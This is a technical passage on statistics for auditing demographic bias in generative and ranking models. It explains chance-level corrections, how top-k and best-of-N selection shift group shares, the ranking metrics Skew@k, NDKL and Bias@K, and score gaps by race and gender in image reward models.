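The correction subtracts the average of the estimated σ_k² values from the measured variance. Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became common in meta-analysis for measuring how much results vary between studies. If the difference is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

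In one of their test cases, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. Each group's sampling variance σ_k² is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the measured variance between groups averages 0.0032 even though the true variance is zero. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

Two details of the correction matter more with ten images than with 50 people. Lum and colleagues estimate σ_k² as Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k, which on average is only (n_k − 1)/n_k of the true value. With ten images per prompt, subtracting this estimate removes only 90% of the noise on average. Dividing by n_k − 1 instead of n_k corrects the bias. Replacing negative results with zero also raises the average, so an auditor averaging many corrected scores should keep the negative ones.

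### Why the bootstrap adds more noise

An ordinary bootstrap interval can miss the true variation even with the corrected estimator. To make a bootstrap sample, the auditor draws n_k results with replacement from the n_k observed in each group. The observed value Y_k already differs from μ_k by chance, and the bootstrap value Y_k* differs from Y_k by chance as well. Lum and colleagues calculate the combined variance as:

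Var(Y_k*) = 2μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k − μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k²

This is nearly twice the original σ_k². Subtracting σ_k² only once leaves the second layer of noise in place, so the whole interval is too high. Their double-corrected estimator subtracts both layers from each bootstrap sample, replacing the unknown μ_k with Y_k*.

The test used 100 groups with 5,000 people in total. Groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true performance was either 80% for all groups or spread from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance over 1,000 repetitions.

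| True performance | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult income dataset, which has records for 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. They trained a classifier on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was 87.3% accurate on the rest. They compared the rate of positive predictions, the false positive rate and the true positive rate (the proportion of high earners correctly identified) across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age. Some groups were tiny, such as the oldest age group, which made up 0.1% of the test data.

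The largest change was in the true positive rate. The uncorrected intervals for race and for age excluded zero, which would normally count as strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The classifier may still perform better for some groups than others, since a substantial difference could go undetected in groups this small. But the uncorrected intervals are weak evidence of a disparity, because they would exclude zero for nearly any model. A variance can't be negative, and noisy groups almost never have identical results.

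The same problem arises when an auditor uses a Dirichlet-multinomial interval for an unsigned skew score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends these intervals when any count is in single digits. They work well for a group's share or a signed difference between groups. But if the auditor computes a majority share or an L2 distance for each simulated set of shares, every result will be above the score's minimum, even when the ten images split five to five.

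Finding the largest error across many groups adds a further difficulty. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) explains that estimates for the smallest groups can be so erratic that the bootstrap can't reliably determine this maximum. A single margin wide enough for the smallest groups would also be far too wide for the others. The paper proposes giving small groups less weight when calculating the margin.

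A double bootstrap, which is different from the double correction, resamples each bootstrap sample again to adjust the interval. It has had mixed results. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports simulations of fairness measures in which ordinary bootstrap intervals for one type of model contained the true value 89% to 94% of the time, and the double bootstrap did better. For logistic regression, the ordinary bootstrap did better, with intervals that contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for the double bootstrap.

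### Choosing a remedy

An exact correction is available for the squared parity gap. With two groups and equal shares as the reference, the following estimate is right on average at any sample size above one:

(p̂ − 1/2)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

It averages zero for a balanced model and 0.01 for a 60/40 model, whether the auditor generates ten images per prompt or a hundred. A single prompt can give a negative value, which is necessary for the average to be correct.

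*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) shows the benefit of an unbiased metric in a related setting, measuring image quality. It compares two metrics, FID and KID, on the same medical images. When the sample fell from 600 images to 50, FID worsened by a median of 29%, while KID, which is unbiased, did not change. Rare demographic groups have the fewest images, so FID would have made the generator look worse for them even if its images of them were just as good.

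Correcting the average doesn't make the measurement more precise, though. With 83 prompts and ten images each, the uncorrected majority share and the corrected squared gap both separate a balanced model from a 60/40 model by about 1.5 standard errors.

A signed difference can detect skew better than an absolute one. If the 60/40 model favours men on every prompt, the average share of men separates it from a balanced model by about four standard errors, using the same 830 images. The signed average has no chance level to subtract, but it misses a model that favours men for some prompts and women for others. An auditor can address this by fixing the expected direction for each profession in advance, for example from workforce statistics, and measuring how far the images lean that way. Choosing the direction from the images would be equivalent to taking the absolute value again.

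When a metric has no exact correction, an auditor can simulate its chance level:

1. For each prompt, draw as many random labels as there are usable images, using the reference shares as probabilities.
2. Calculate the full score, including any averaging over prompts.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Compare the real score with the average and spread of the simulated ones.

Simulating a balanced model works for any metric and for prompts with different numbers of images. For 83 prompts with ten images each, 95% of balanced models would have a majority share between about 60.2% and 64.4%. A score of 83% is clearly outside that range, but a model with a true 60/40 split would score inside it about 40% of the time. The simulation can test whether a model is balanced, but it can't convert a score into the true amount of skew, for the same reason that subtracting 12.3 points can't.

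*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar test for classifiers. The test, called MATCH, measures how unusual a small group's score would be if the group followed the same distribution as a larger reference group. For example, if the reference rate is 75%, a score of 80% from 100 people is higher than about 90% of the scores expected by chance.

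They also propose a correction, cross-prior smoothing, which mixes a small group's results with everyone else's by counting the other groups' proportions as λ extra observations, with λ usually between 5 and 20. In tests on income data and on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal risk scores, they repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 150 people and compared the results with those for the whole group. Smoothing reduced the average squared error for all 15 metrics tested. In a skew audit, though, it would make an unusually skewed prompt look more ordinary than it is. With ten images and λ = 10, half of the prompt's estimate would come from other prompts.

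Briscoe and colleagues found significant bias below 50 observations and negligible bias near 100, but that threshold shouldn't carry over to skew scores. They use "bias" for the way scores jump around when only a few values are possible, which they distinguish from the usual statistical meaning. Accuracy, one of their metrics, is correct on average at any sample size, whereas the majority share of a balanced model is still four points too high on average with 100 images.

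Generating more images reduces both the bias and the noise, but slowly. Reducing the majority share's excess to two percentage points takes about 400 images per prompt, and reducing it to one takes about 1,600. KL divergence appears to improve faster because it depends on the square of the gap, so its chance level falls in proportion to 1/n. When two models have different numbers of images, cutting both sets to the same size gives them the same chance level, but noise will still inflate the less skewed model's score more.

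## Counting only the highest-ranked outputs

Generating more images reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove a shift caused by ranking. That shift depends only on each group's share before selection and its selection rate.

### How selection changes the odds

Suppose groups A and B have shares p_A and p_B in a full random sample, and selection rates s_A and s_B. Out of N outputs, about N·p_A show group A, and N·p_A·s_A of those survive. The same goes for group B, so after selection:

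odds of A to B = (p_A / p_B) × (s_A / s_B)

Odds are one group's share divided by the other's, so a 60/40 split has odds of 1.5. With more than two groups, the identity holds for every pair, and group g's share becomes p_g·s_g divided by the sum of that product over all groups.

The identity holds however the selection is made, whether by a filter, a ranking, best-of-N or a human editor. The CLIP-filtered web photographs from the first section can serve as a check. The odds of women to men were 0.796 before the filter, and women's selection rate was 0.902 times men's. Multiplying the two gives 0.718, which matches the ratio of the 608 women to the 847 men who remained.

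A given ratio of selection rates changes a group's share most when the groups start out even. A ratio of 1.5 raises a share of 50% to 60%, but it raises 90% only to 93%. An auditor who looks only at percentage points could therefore judge the same ranking harmless on one model and serious on another. Selection can also reduce skew if the group with the lower selection rate starts out as the majority.

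*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) reports a similar effect in text. It tests decision models, language models that choose among fixed options and return a probability for each. Their makers advise acting only on confident answers. Havinga gave the models questions from the BBQ benchmark that describe two people and ask which one fits a stereotype, but don't supply the evidence needed to answer. IBM's granite-switch named one of the two people 347 times, and 76% of those answers followed the stereotype. Among the 212 of these answers that passed a confidence threshold, the share was 85%.

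Those figures imply that the threshold kept about 68% of the stereotyped answers and 38% of the others. The stereotyped share rose from 81% to 100% for Perplexity's model, though only 16 of its 43 answers passed the threshold. For Liquid AI's d1, the share fell from 72% to 67%, but only 30 of its 124 answers passed, so that difference is well within random error.

### A small gap in scores

To see how large a shift to expect, suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Group B has a mean of 0 and group A a mean of d. A system keeps every output that scores above a threshold t, so the selection rates are:

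s_A = 1 − Φ(t − d) and s_B = 1 − Φ(t)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. For a model that draws both groups equally often, t is the value at which the average of the two rates equals the fraction of outputs kept.

When d = 0.2 and the system keeps a quarter of the outputs, the cutoff t is 0.78. The system keeps 28.2% of group A's outputs and 21.8% of group B's, a ratio of 1.29, so group A makes up 56% of the kept outputs. The table gives group A's share at three cutoffs, for large pools from a 50/50 model.

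| Group A's scores compared with group B's | Top quarter | Top sixteenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.2 standard deviations higher | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Mean 0.5 standard deviations higher | 66% | 73% | 80% |
| Same mean, standard deviation 20% larger | 54% | 64% | 76% |

A gap of d = 0.2 would be hard to notice by looking at scores, because a random output from group A scores higher than a random output from group B only 56% of the time. But at score x, group A outnumbers group B by a factor of exp(dx − d²/2), which rises from 1.2 at a score of 1 to 1.8 at a score of 3. A stricter cutoff therefore increases group A's share of the selected outputs.

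Best-of-N selection produces slightly smaller shifts than those in the table, because the top output in a small batch sometimes scores below the threshold for the top 1/N of a large pool. With a gap of 0.2, the top output comes from group A in about 55% of batches of 4 and 59% of batches of 16. With a gap of 0.5, the figures are about 63% and 71%.

In the example with a gap of 0.2, group A's share of the top quarter is only six points above parity, but the ranking fails the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule as requiring the underrepresented group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. Group B's rate in the top quarter is 77% of group A's.

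### Equal averages with unequal spread

In the last row of the table, both groups have the same average score, but Group A's scores vary more, so more of them fall at both extremes. A strict cutoff picks from the upper extreme. This difference in spread skews the top quarter less than a 0.2 gap in means does, but it skews the top sixteenth more.

Emelianov and colleagues analysed this effect for hiring and college admissions. In their model, true quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups, but the decision maker sees each candidate's quality plus random noise, which is larger for one group. They prove that a decision maker who ranks candidates on these noisy estimates selects the noisier group at a higher rate when fewer than half the candidates get through, and at a lower rate when more than half do. At exactly half, the rates are equal. In one of their illustrations, the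 noisier group makes up 40% of candidates and its noise is 15 times as large. If the decision maker took the top 15%, that group would fill about 80% of the places.

The same reversal appears in the 50/50 example. Group A makes up 54% of the top quarter but just under 49% of the images left when a filter discards only the lowest quarter. An auditor who tests a scorer with a lenient filter could therefore conclude that it slightly disfavours group A, even though a product that uses the same scorer to keep only the best few images strongly favours that group.

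An image scorer trained on few pictures of a group might well score that group more erratically, so unequal noise is plausible here too. Emelianov and colleagues also prove that choosing the same fraction from each group raises the average true quality of those selected, because many of the noisier group's high scorers were lucky. That result assumes that the groups are equal in quality and that the scores aren't biased on average. The second assumption can fail, since Abdel Magid and colleagues found that race and gender predicted reward-model scores in their counterfactual image sets.

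### When the two shares agree

Each group's share of the top-k outputs matches its share of the full random sample only if all groups have the same selection rate or the model produces only one group. Selection rates are equal at any cutoff if scores have the same distribution in every group. They are also equal when the system keeps every output, so any shift disappears as k approaches the size of the pool.

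*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) offers a partial test of this. The study asked language models to choose references from a pool of 48 and measured gender bias in the choices. For the two models with the most consistent bias, GPT-4o and Sonnet, the bias tended to fall as the number of references rose, but not significantly, and it remained when they chose 30 of the 48. The slow decline fits the identity, since a selector can keep most of a pool and still reject mainly members of one group.

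Rates can also be equal at one cutoff by coincidence, as they are in the unequal-spread example when exactly half of the outputs are selected, so equal rates at one k are only weak evidence of equal rates at any other.

Even with equal rates, the two measured shares will differ by chance, so the auditor needs an error estimate for the ratio. For independent outputs, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately:

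√( (1 − s_A)/m_A + (1 − s_B)/m_B )

Here m_A and m_B are the numbers of outputs kept from each group. For the CLIP-filtered photographs, the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.99 for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and the top quarter kept, the auditor would need to label a pool of about 750 images for the expected ratio to be two standard errors from 1.

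### Skew@k, MinSkew@k and MaxSkew@k

Research on search engines has its own metrics for the top of a list, and audits of image models have borrowed several of them. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, introduced Skew@k for LinkedIn's recruiter search. If p_g,k is group g's share of the top k results and q_g is its reference share:

Skew_g@k = ln( p_g,k / q_g )

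Zero means parity, 0.69 means twice the reference share and −0.69 means half of it. MinSkew@k is the lowest value among all the groups, and MaxSkew@k is the highest. In their example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify for a search, and the top 100 results contain 20 men. The skew is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for women. (The paper prints −0.3 for the men, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

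The reference distribution determines what Skew@k measures. Geyik and colleagues use the gender split among qualified candidates, which isolates the effect of the ranking. With this reference, the difference between two groups' skews is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their selection rates. In the example, the men's skew of −0.69 minus the women's skew of 0.29 is −0.98, so a qualified man's chance of reaching the top 100 is about 0.375 times a qualified woman's.

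With equal shares as the reference, the generator and the ranking both contribute. If p_g is the group's share in the full random sample:

ln( p_g,k / q_g ) = ln( p_g / q_g ) + ln( p_g,k / p_g )

Suppose a model draws men 60% of the time and the top-k outputs are 70% men. The total skew is 0.336, of which the generator accounts for 0.182 and the ranking for 0.154.

Like the unsigned scores in the previous section, MaxSkew@k and MinSkew@k have nonzero averages even for a balanced model. With two groups and equal shares as the reference, such a model's average MaxSkew is 0.21 for ten random outputs and 0.025 for a thousand. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, used MaxSkew@1000 to test how CLIP and related models rank faces for queries such as "a photo of a good person". The models' gender scores ranged from 0.185 to 0.292, far above chance. If the target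 is equal shares, those scores mean that roughly 60% to 67% of the top thousand faces were of one gender.

In a three-week test at LinkedIn in 2018, Geyik and colleagues re-ranked the results for half of several hundred thousand recruiter accounts so that each gender met a minimum count at every position. Average MinSkew@100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. A random draw of 100 candidates from an evenly split pool would average about −0.085, so some of the original skew was probably chance, and the re-ranked lists matched their pools more closely than random selection would.

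A small k can also leave a group out of the top k, which makes its skew the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. Small samples often miss rare groups by chance, so auditors will often get this result unless they adjust the formula. Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022), in *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness*, add that the minimum and maximum skew reflect only the most extreme groups. With eight groups, the other six could change places without affecting either number.

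The names aren't standard either. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) defines Skew without the logarithm, so a value of 1 means parity in that version but 2.7 times the reference share in the original.

### NDKL and the first position

Skew@k depends on the choice of k. Normalised discounted KL divergence, or NDKL, avoids that choice by checking every position in the list. For a list of n outputs:

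NDKL = (1/Z) · Σ KL_i / log₂(i + 1)

NDKL is a weighted average of KL_i from i = 1 to n, where KL_i is the KL divergence between the group shares in the top i outputs and the reference distribution. Each KL_i has weight 1/log₂(i + 1), so early positions count most, and Z is the sum of these weights.

*Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) gives zero as the minimum and says that a perfectly interleaved ranking reaches it. No list of single-group outputs can do so when two groups both have a positive reference share. The top 1 contains one output, which belongs to one group, so the shares at that position are always 100% and 0%. Here is the calculation for a list of four that alternates between the groups, with equal shares as the reference:

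| Position | Shares so far | KL (nats) | Weight | KL × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 0% | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.631 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% / 33% | 0.057 | 0.500 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.431 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.721 and the weights to 2.562, so NDKL is 0.28 nats. That is the lowest score any list of four can get, yet it is 41% of the worst score, 0.69, which a list with only one group would get. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) correctly states that NDKL is zero if and only if the shares match the target at every position, which is impossible with two groups because the first position can hold only one of them.

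The minimum falls as the list gets longer, because the first position carries less of the total weight. A randomly ordered list from a balanced model scores higher still:

| List length | Lowest possible NDKL | Average for a balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

An NDKL of 0.16 is therefore the lowest possible score for ten images but a poor score for a hundred, so scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable. For lists of a thousand or more, the minimum is below 0.01, so this minimum hardly affects the CLIP results of Berg and colleagues.

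NDKL's forerunner, rKL, largely avoids the problem. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016) defines rKL so that it compares group shares only in the top 10, the top 20 and so on. A list that alternates between two groups therefore scores zero when the target is equal shares. Chance alone can still raise the score above zero, and rKL can't be used on a list of fewer than ten outputs.

NDKL also ignores direction. A list with men at the top gets the same score as its mirror image with women at the top, as Geyik and colleagues acknowledge. Sakai and colleagues object that KL divergence has no upper limit. If a group's reference share is 5% and one of its members comes first, the divergence at that position is 3.0. They prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit and is defined even when a reference share is zero.

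The weights are also open to dispute. NDKL gives the 300th position 12% of the weight of the first, but Ghosh and colleagues argue that attention falls much faster than these logarithmic weights do. Their attention measure gives the 300th position about 1%. If a product shows four images side by side, equal weights may be more realistic than either set.

One model can be less skewed than another by MaxSkew@k but more skewed by NDKL. Berg and colleagues compared versions of an image model trained with and without self-supervision, a way of learning from images without labels. Self-supervision lowered MaxSkew@1000 from 0.259 to 0.231 but raised NDKL slightly, from 0.115 to 0.117. The NDKL difference is tiny, but an auditor reporting only that metric would have missed the improvement in the top thousand.

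### Bias@K

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, used a simpler metric for image search. For each query, they count the images among the top K that show only men and those that show only women:

Δ_K = (men − women) / (men + women)

Δ_K runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean more men. If no image in the top K qualifies, Δ_K is 0. Bias@K is the average of Δ_K over all queries. Because Δ_K is signed, Bias@K averages zero for a balanced source at any K, but queries that lean in opposite directions cancel out.

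They took captions from the COCO photograph collection, replaced gendered words with neutral ones, and used CLIP to search 1,000 images for each caption. Bias@10 was 0.2648, which they describe as about 6.4 men in every 10 retrieved images. The formula gives (1 + 0.2648)/2, or about 6.3 in every 10 images that have a gender label.

CLIP's Bias@1 was much lower, at 0.09, and Bias@5 was 0.20. The rule that gives a query a score of 0 when it returns no gendered image could produce this pattern even if the top of the list is no fairer than the rest. Suppose that, at every position, one image in three has a gender label and 63% of those show men. Two-thirds of queries would then score 0 at K = 1 because they had no gendered image, compared with about 2% at K = 10. Bias@1, Bias@5 and Bias@10 would be about 0.09, 0.23 and 0.26, close to the reported values.

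Wang and colleagues recommend K = 10 over K = 1 because the results vary less. That is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't help an auditor of a product that shows only one image.

Measured skew depends on the size of the pool as well as K. When CLIP searched 5,000 images instead of 1,000, Bias@10 fell from 0.265 to 0.213. For SCAN, a model trained specifically for this kind of search, Bias@10 barely changed, from 0.251 to 0.248. In the normal model above, choosing the top ten from a larger pool increases the shift, but CLIP's result shows that real scores don't always behave that way.

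### The most toxic completions

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) show in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of k. They prompted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with text from BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia sentence openings about people from different groups. For each prompt, they generated 20 completions of ten tokens and ranked them by their scores from a toxicity classifier. They then compared groups using only the most toxic completion, the two most toxic, and so on up to all 20.

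When only the most toxic completion was counted, text generated from prompts about Hispanic and Latino Americans was 1.32 times as toxic as text generated from prompts about European Americans. The ratio was 1.05 over the ten most toxic completions. For women compared with men, the ratio fell from 1.14 for the most toxic completion to 1.03 for the five most toxic.

These are ratios of toxicity scores. The prompt already names the group, so there are no group shares to measure and the selection identity doesn't apply. Extremes are still sensitive to spread, so two groups can have nearly the same average toxicity while one has more very toxic completions. Akyürek and colleagues don't give error margins for the ratios, and a maximum is usually noisier than an average, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The experiment is evidence that the choice matters, but weak evidence about how current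 models treat these groups.

### Why the worst of n grows with n

A statistic based on the worst output also depends on how many outputs the auditor generated. If each completion is toxic with probability p, the chance of at least one toxic completion among n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 2%, that is 40% with 25 completions and 87% with 100. The expected maximum score rises too, because an extra completion can raise the maximum but never lower it. *Aya Model* (2024) reports both statistics for a multilingual language model and notes that they increase with the number of samples.

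Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured this growth in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They had GPT-2 generate texts without a prompt and scored each one for toxicity from 0 to 1. The expected maximum score was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. By this measure, an auditor who compared 100 GPT-2 texts with 25 others from the same model would find the larger set 1.48 times as toxic, a larger ratio than the 1.32 between the two ethnic groups.

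Using the same n for each group removes that error, but the comparison still depends on n. Suppose the chance of a toxic completion is 2% for one group and 1% for another. The chance of seeing at least one is 1.8 times as high for the first group with 25 completions, but only 1.4 times as high with 100, because both chances approach 100% as n grows. The difference in expected maximum scores can instead increase with n. If two groups have normally distributed scores with the same mean, but one group's standard deviation is 20% larger, the gap between their expected maxima grows from 0.39 times the smaller standard deviation at n = 25 to 0.50 times at n = 100.

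A worst-case statistic is still useful when a single bad output does real harm, but n, the number of outputs sampled, should match the number generated in actual use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes this approach for harmful answers. It uses risk estimates from a test set of queries to calculate the chance that the worst of n future queries will exceed a given risk.

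### Measuring the product or the generator

The case for counting only the top-k outputs is that those are the ones people see. If a product generates four images and shows only the highest-scoring one, a score gap of 0.5 in favour of men would mean that users see a man about 63% of the time, even though the underlying model is balanced.

Havinga argues that audits should measure a model's outputs the way its application uses them. In one test, models had to guess the gender of a child who had written a phrase that gave no clue to it. Counting only "girl" and "boy", Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59%. But an application acts on the most probable answer, and 89% of the top answers that named either one were "girl". An audit of the average probability alone would have missed most of the skew.

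Counting only the top answer can also miss a preference that appears in the probabilities. Havinga changed only the person's gender in descriptions of decisions about loans, visas and similar matters. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer, but the change altered the top answer in only about 1% to 3.5% of pairs.

A full random sample describes the generator whatever happens to its outputs later. This is useful because several products may use the same model with different rankings, and a company can replace a scorer without changing the model. A full sample is also more precise for the same number of generated images, because the auditor counts all of them instead of only the top few.

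An auditor who has the full sample and its scores can calculate the share for any k, but the top-k share alone isn't enough to work out how the generator and the ranking each contributed. Suppose 60% of a product's top-ranked images show men. The generator could be balanced, with a ranking that keeps men at 1.5 times the rate of women. It could also draw 60% men with a neutral ranking, or 75% men with a ranking that keeps them at half the rate of women. Removing the ranking would lower the share of men to 50% in the first case, leave it at 60% in the second, and raise it to 75% in the third.

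## Image scorers that favour some groups

The previous section's examples assumed a score gap between two groups. Several studies have measured such gaps in scorers that developers use. VQAScore, like CLIP, rates how well an image matches a text. Its score is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "Yes" when asked if the image shows the text. LAION-Aesthetics scores an image without using the prompt. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are trained on people's choices between generated images.

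Developers use scorers at five points:

- when filtering training data, to discard images that match their captions poorly
- when fine-tuning a generator, to adjust its weights so that its images score higher
- when optimising the starting noise, to raise the score of a single image without changing the weights
- in best-of-N, to choose which finished image the user sees
- in evaluation, to compare one generator with another

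Only filtering and best-of-N have selection rates, because only they choose among existing images. Fine-tuning and noise optimisation can create images that the original generator would almost never produce.

### Early filtering and reranking with CLIP

OpenAI's first text-to-image generator, DALL·E, already used best-of-N selection. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) drew 512 images per caption and ranked them with CLIP. Their comparison with earlier generators shows only the top-ranked image, while OpenAI's announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), showed the top 32. If CLIP had scored one of two groups 0.2 standard deviations higher than the other, and the generator had produced both equally often, the higher-scoring group would have appeared in about 60% of the top 32 images and 65% of the top-ranked ones.

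Other researchers adopted the method. For each text, *Z-LaVI* (2022) collected 100 images from Bing and 100 from a smaller generator, DALL·E-mini, and kept the ten that CLIP ranked highest. The share of each group in those ten would reflect the combined effects of the search engine, the generator and CLIP.

The CLIP-filtered web photographs in earlier sections come from DataComp, a benchmark for building training sets. Its standard filter keeps the 30% of image-text pairs with the highest CLIP scores. *Who's in and who's out?* reports selection rates of 25% for images labelled female and 28% for those labelled male, using labels assigned by comparing each face with reference portraits. When Amazon Rekognition, a commercial classifier, labelled about 11,000 faces from the same sample, the gap in selection rates was 3.8 points, more than four times its standard error. By Rekognition's labels,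 there were 42.1% more male than female images before filtering and 63.9% more after, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%.

Some gaps run in the opposite direction to the overall figure. Among the youngest faces, the filter kept female images at a higher rate than male ones. By race, it kept images labelled Black most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian. The audit doesn't establish that CLIP reacted to people's appearance, because images of one group may come from websites with better captions.

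### Score gaps in matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used sets of images that show nearly the same scene with a different person, to separate a scorer's response to race and gender from its response to the rest of the picture. CausalFace contains faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people in occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and environments. The prompts described the person as, for example, a doctor, an honest person or a poor person.

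For each scorer, image collection and prompt, they converted the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fitted a linear regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

β₁ and β₂ measure how the score changes with race and gender, and β₃ measures how much the gender gap differs between races. If a scorer responded only to quality and the images were equally good, all three would be zero apart from random error. Abdel Magid and colleagues count a coefficient as significant at the 5% level. Across so many regressions, some would pass that threshold by chance, so the pattern over many prompts is better evidence than any single result.

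Averaged across the scorers, prompts that named an occupation made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps and 23.4 of the 30 where race and gender interacted most. The effect was strongest for the plain faces in CausalFace and weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds also indicate a person's job.

Abdel Magid and colleagues plotted each occupation's gap against the share of women in that job, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The scorers tended to rate men higher in mostly male occupations and women higher in mostly female ones. But they also rated men higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while they didn't rate women higher in mostly male ones.

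Selecting images with such a scorer would push a balanced generator's outputs towards workforce shares in many occupations. The parity gap would then grow if the auditor measured it against equal shares, but could shrink if the auditor measured it against workforce statistics.

For race, Abdel Magid and colleagues ranked the images within each matched set and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last, although the DataComp filter, which also uses CLIP, kept images labelled Black most often. The same kind of scorer can evidently rank groups differently on web captions than on short test prompts.

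### Optimising the starting noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when a scorer guides generation. They used ReNO, a method that repeatedly adjusts the starting noise ε:

ε_new = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p)]

G is the generator, p the prompt and R the scorer. K regularises the noise, η is the step size, and λ sets the weight and direction of the score. The gradient, ∇, gives the change in the noise that raises the bracketed total fastest. They took 100 such steps with each of three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

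Generators rarely depict every group from a neutral prompt, so Abdel Magid and colleagues made three reference images for each combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations. They then searched for starting noise that would produce a similar person from a neutral prompt, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital".

Optimisation changed many of these people's perceived race. Under ImageReward, 76.1% of non-White images became White-presenting, compared with 89.2% under HPS and 36.2% under CLIP. Images that started as White overwhelmingly stayed White. Perceived gender also changed, with more than 39% of female-labelled images becoming male under ImageReward and more than 26% under CLIP.

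To check the role of the score, Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the sign of λ, so that the same procedure lowered the score. Black, Latino and Asian images then kept their labels more often, and under HPS and ImageReward more of the other images became Black-presenting. The direction of the change therefore depends on the score, and is not explained by long optimisation alone pulling unusual images back towards the generator's default. The size of the change is less certain, because noise found by a 400-step search may be less stable than ordinary random noise.

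The group labels add further uncertainty. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged CLIP's numerical representations of real portraits, grouped by the sitters' self-reported race and gender, and gave each generated image the label of the nearest average. But CLIP was also one of the scorers, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of it. Optimisation could therefore move an image closer to the White average in CLIP's representation without changing how a person would see it by as much.

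Tests of CLIP as a labeller also gave different results. Luo and colleagues found that CLIP matched human labels for race in 71.4% of 1,000 generated images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95% to 96% for close-up faces whose race the prompt had specified. Neither test used the portrait averages. Labelling errors could change the percentages considerably, but they are unlikely to explain why the direction reversed when the objective changed.

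### Estimating the effect of best-of-N

The 76.1% and 89.2% figures don't apply to best-of-N. Gradient optimisation can turn a picture of a Black doctor into one of a White doctor, whereas best-of-N can only choose among pictures already generated. If all four candidates show White men, a score gap between groups can't change which group is shown. Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't run a best-of-N experiment; they inferred its effect from the score gaps.

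No study appears to have published a generator's group shares before and after best-of-N selection with a reward model. Xu's similar experiment measured average skin tone rather than group shares. Yin and colleagues compared shares before and after selection, but the shares were of object colours, and they selected images to match target shares. For a helicopter prompt, selection reduced the distance between the actual and target colour shares from 0.406 to zero, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Selection can evidently change shares a lot, but this result doesn't show how much a reward model would change them.

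Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report score gaps in *From Preferences to Prejudice* that allow a rough estimate. They used the image generator FLUX to draw men and women from seven ethnic groups performing 42 actions, such as baking cookies, with 100 images per prompt. Each scorer then rated the images against a prompt that said "person" instead of "man" or "woman". The gap is the average standardised score for men minus the average for women.

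The table applies the normal model from the previous section to a generator that draws men and women equally often, assuming scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1.

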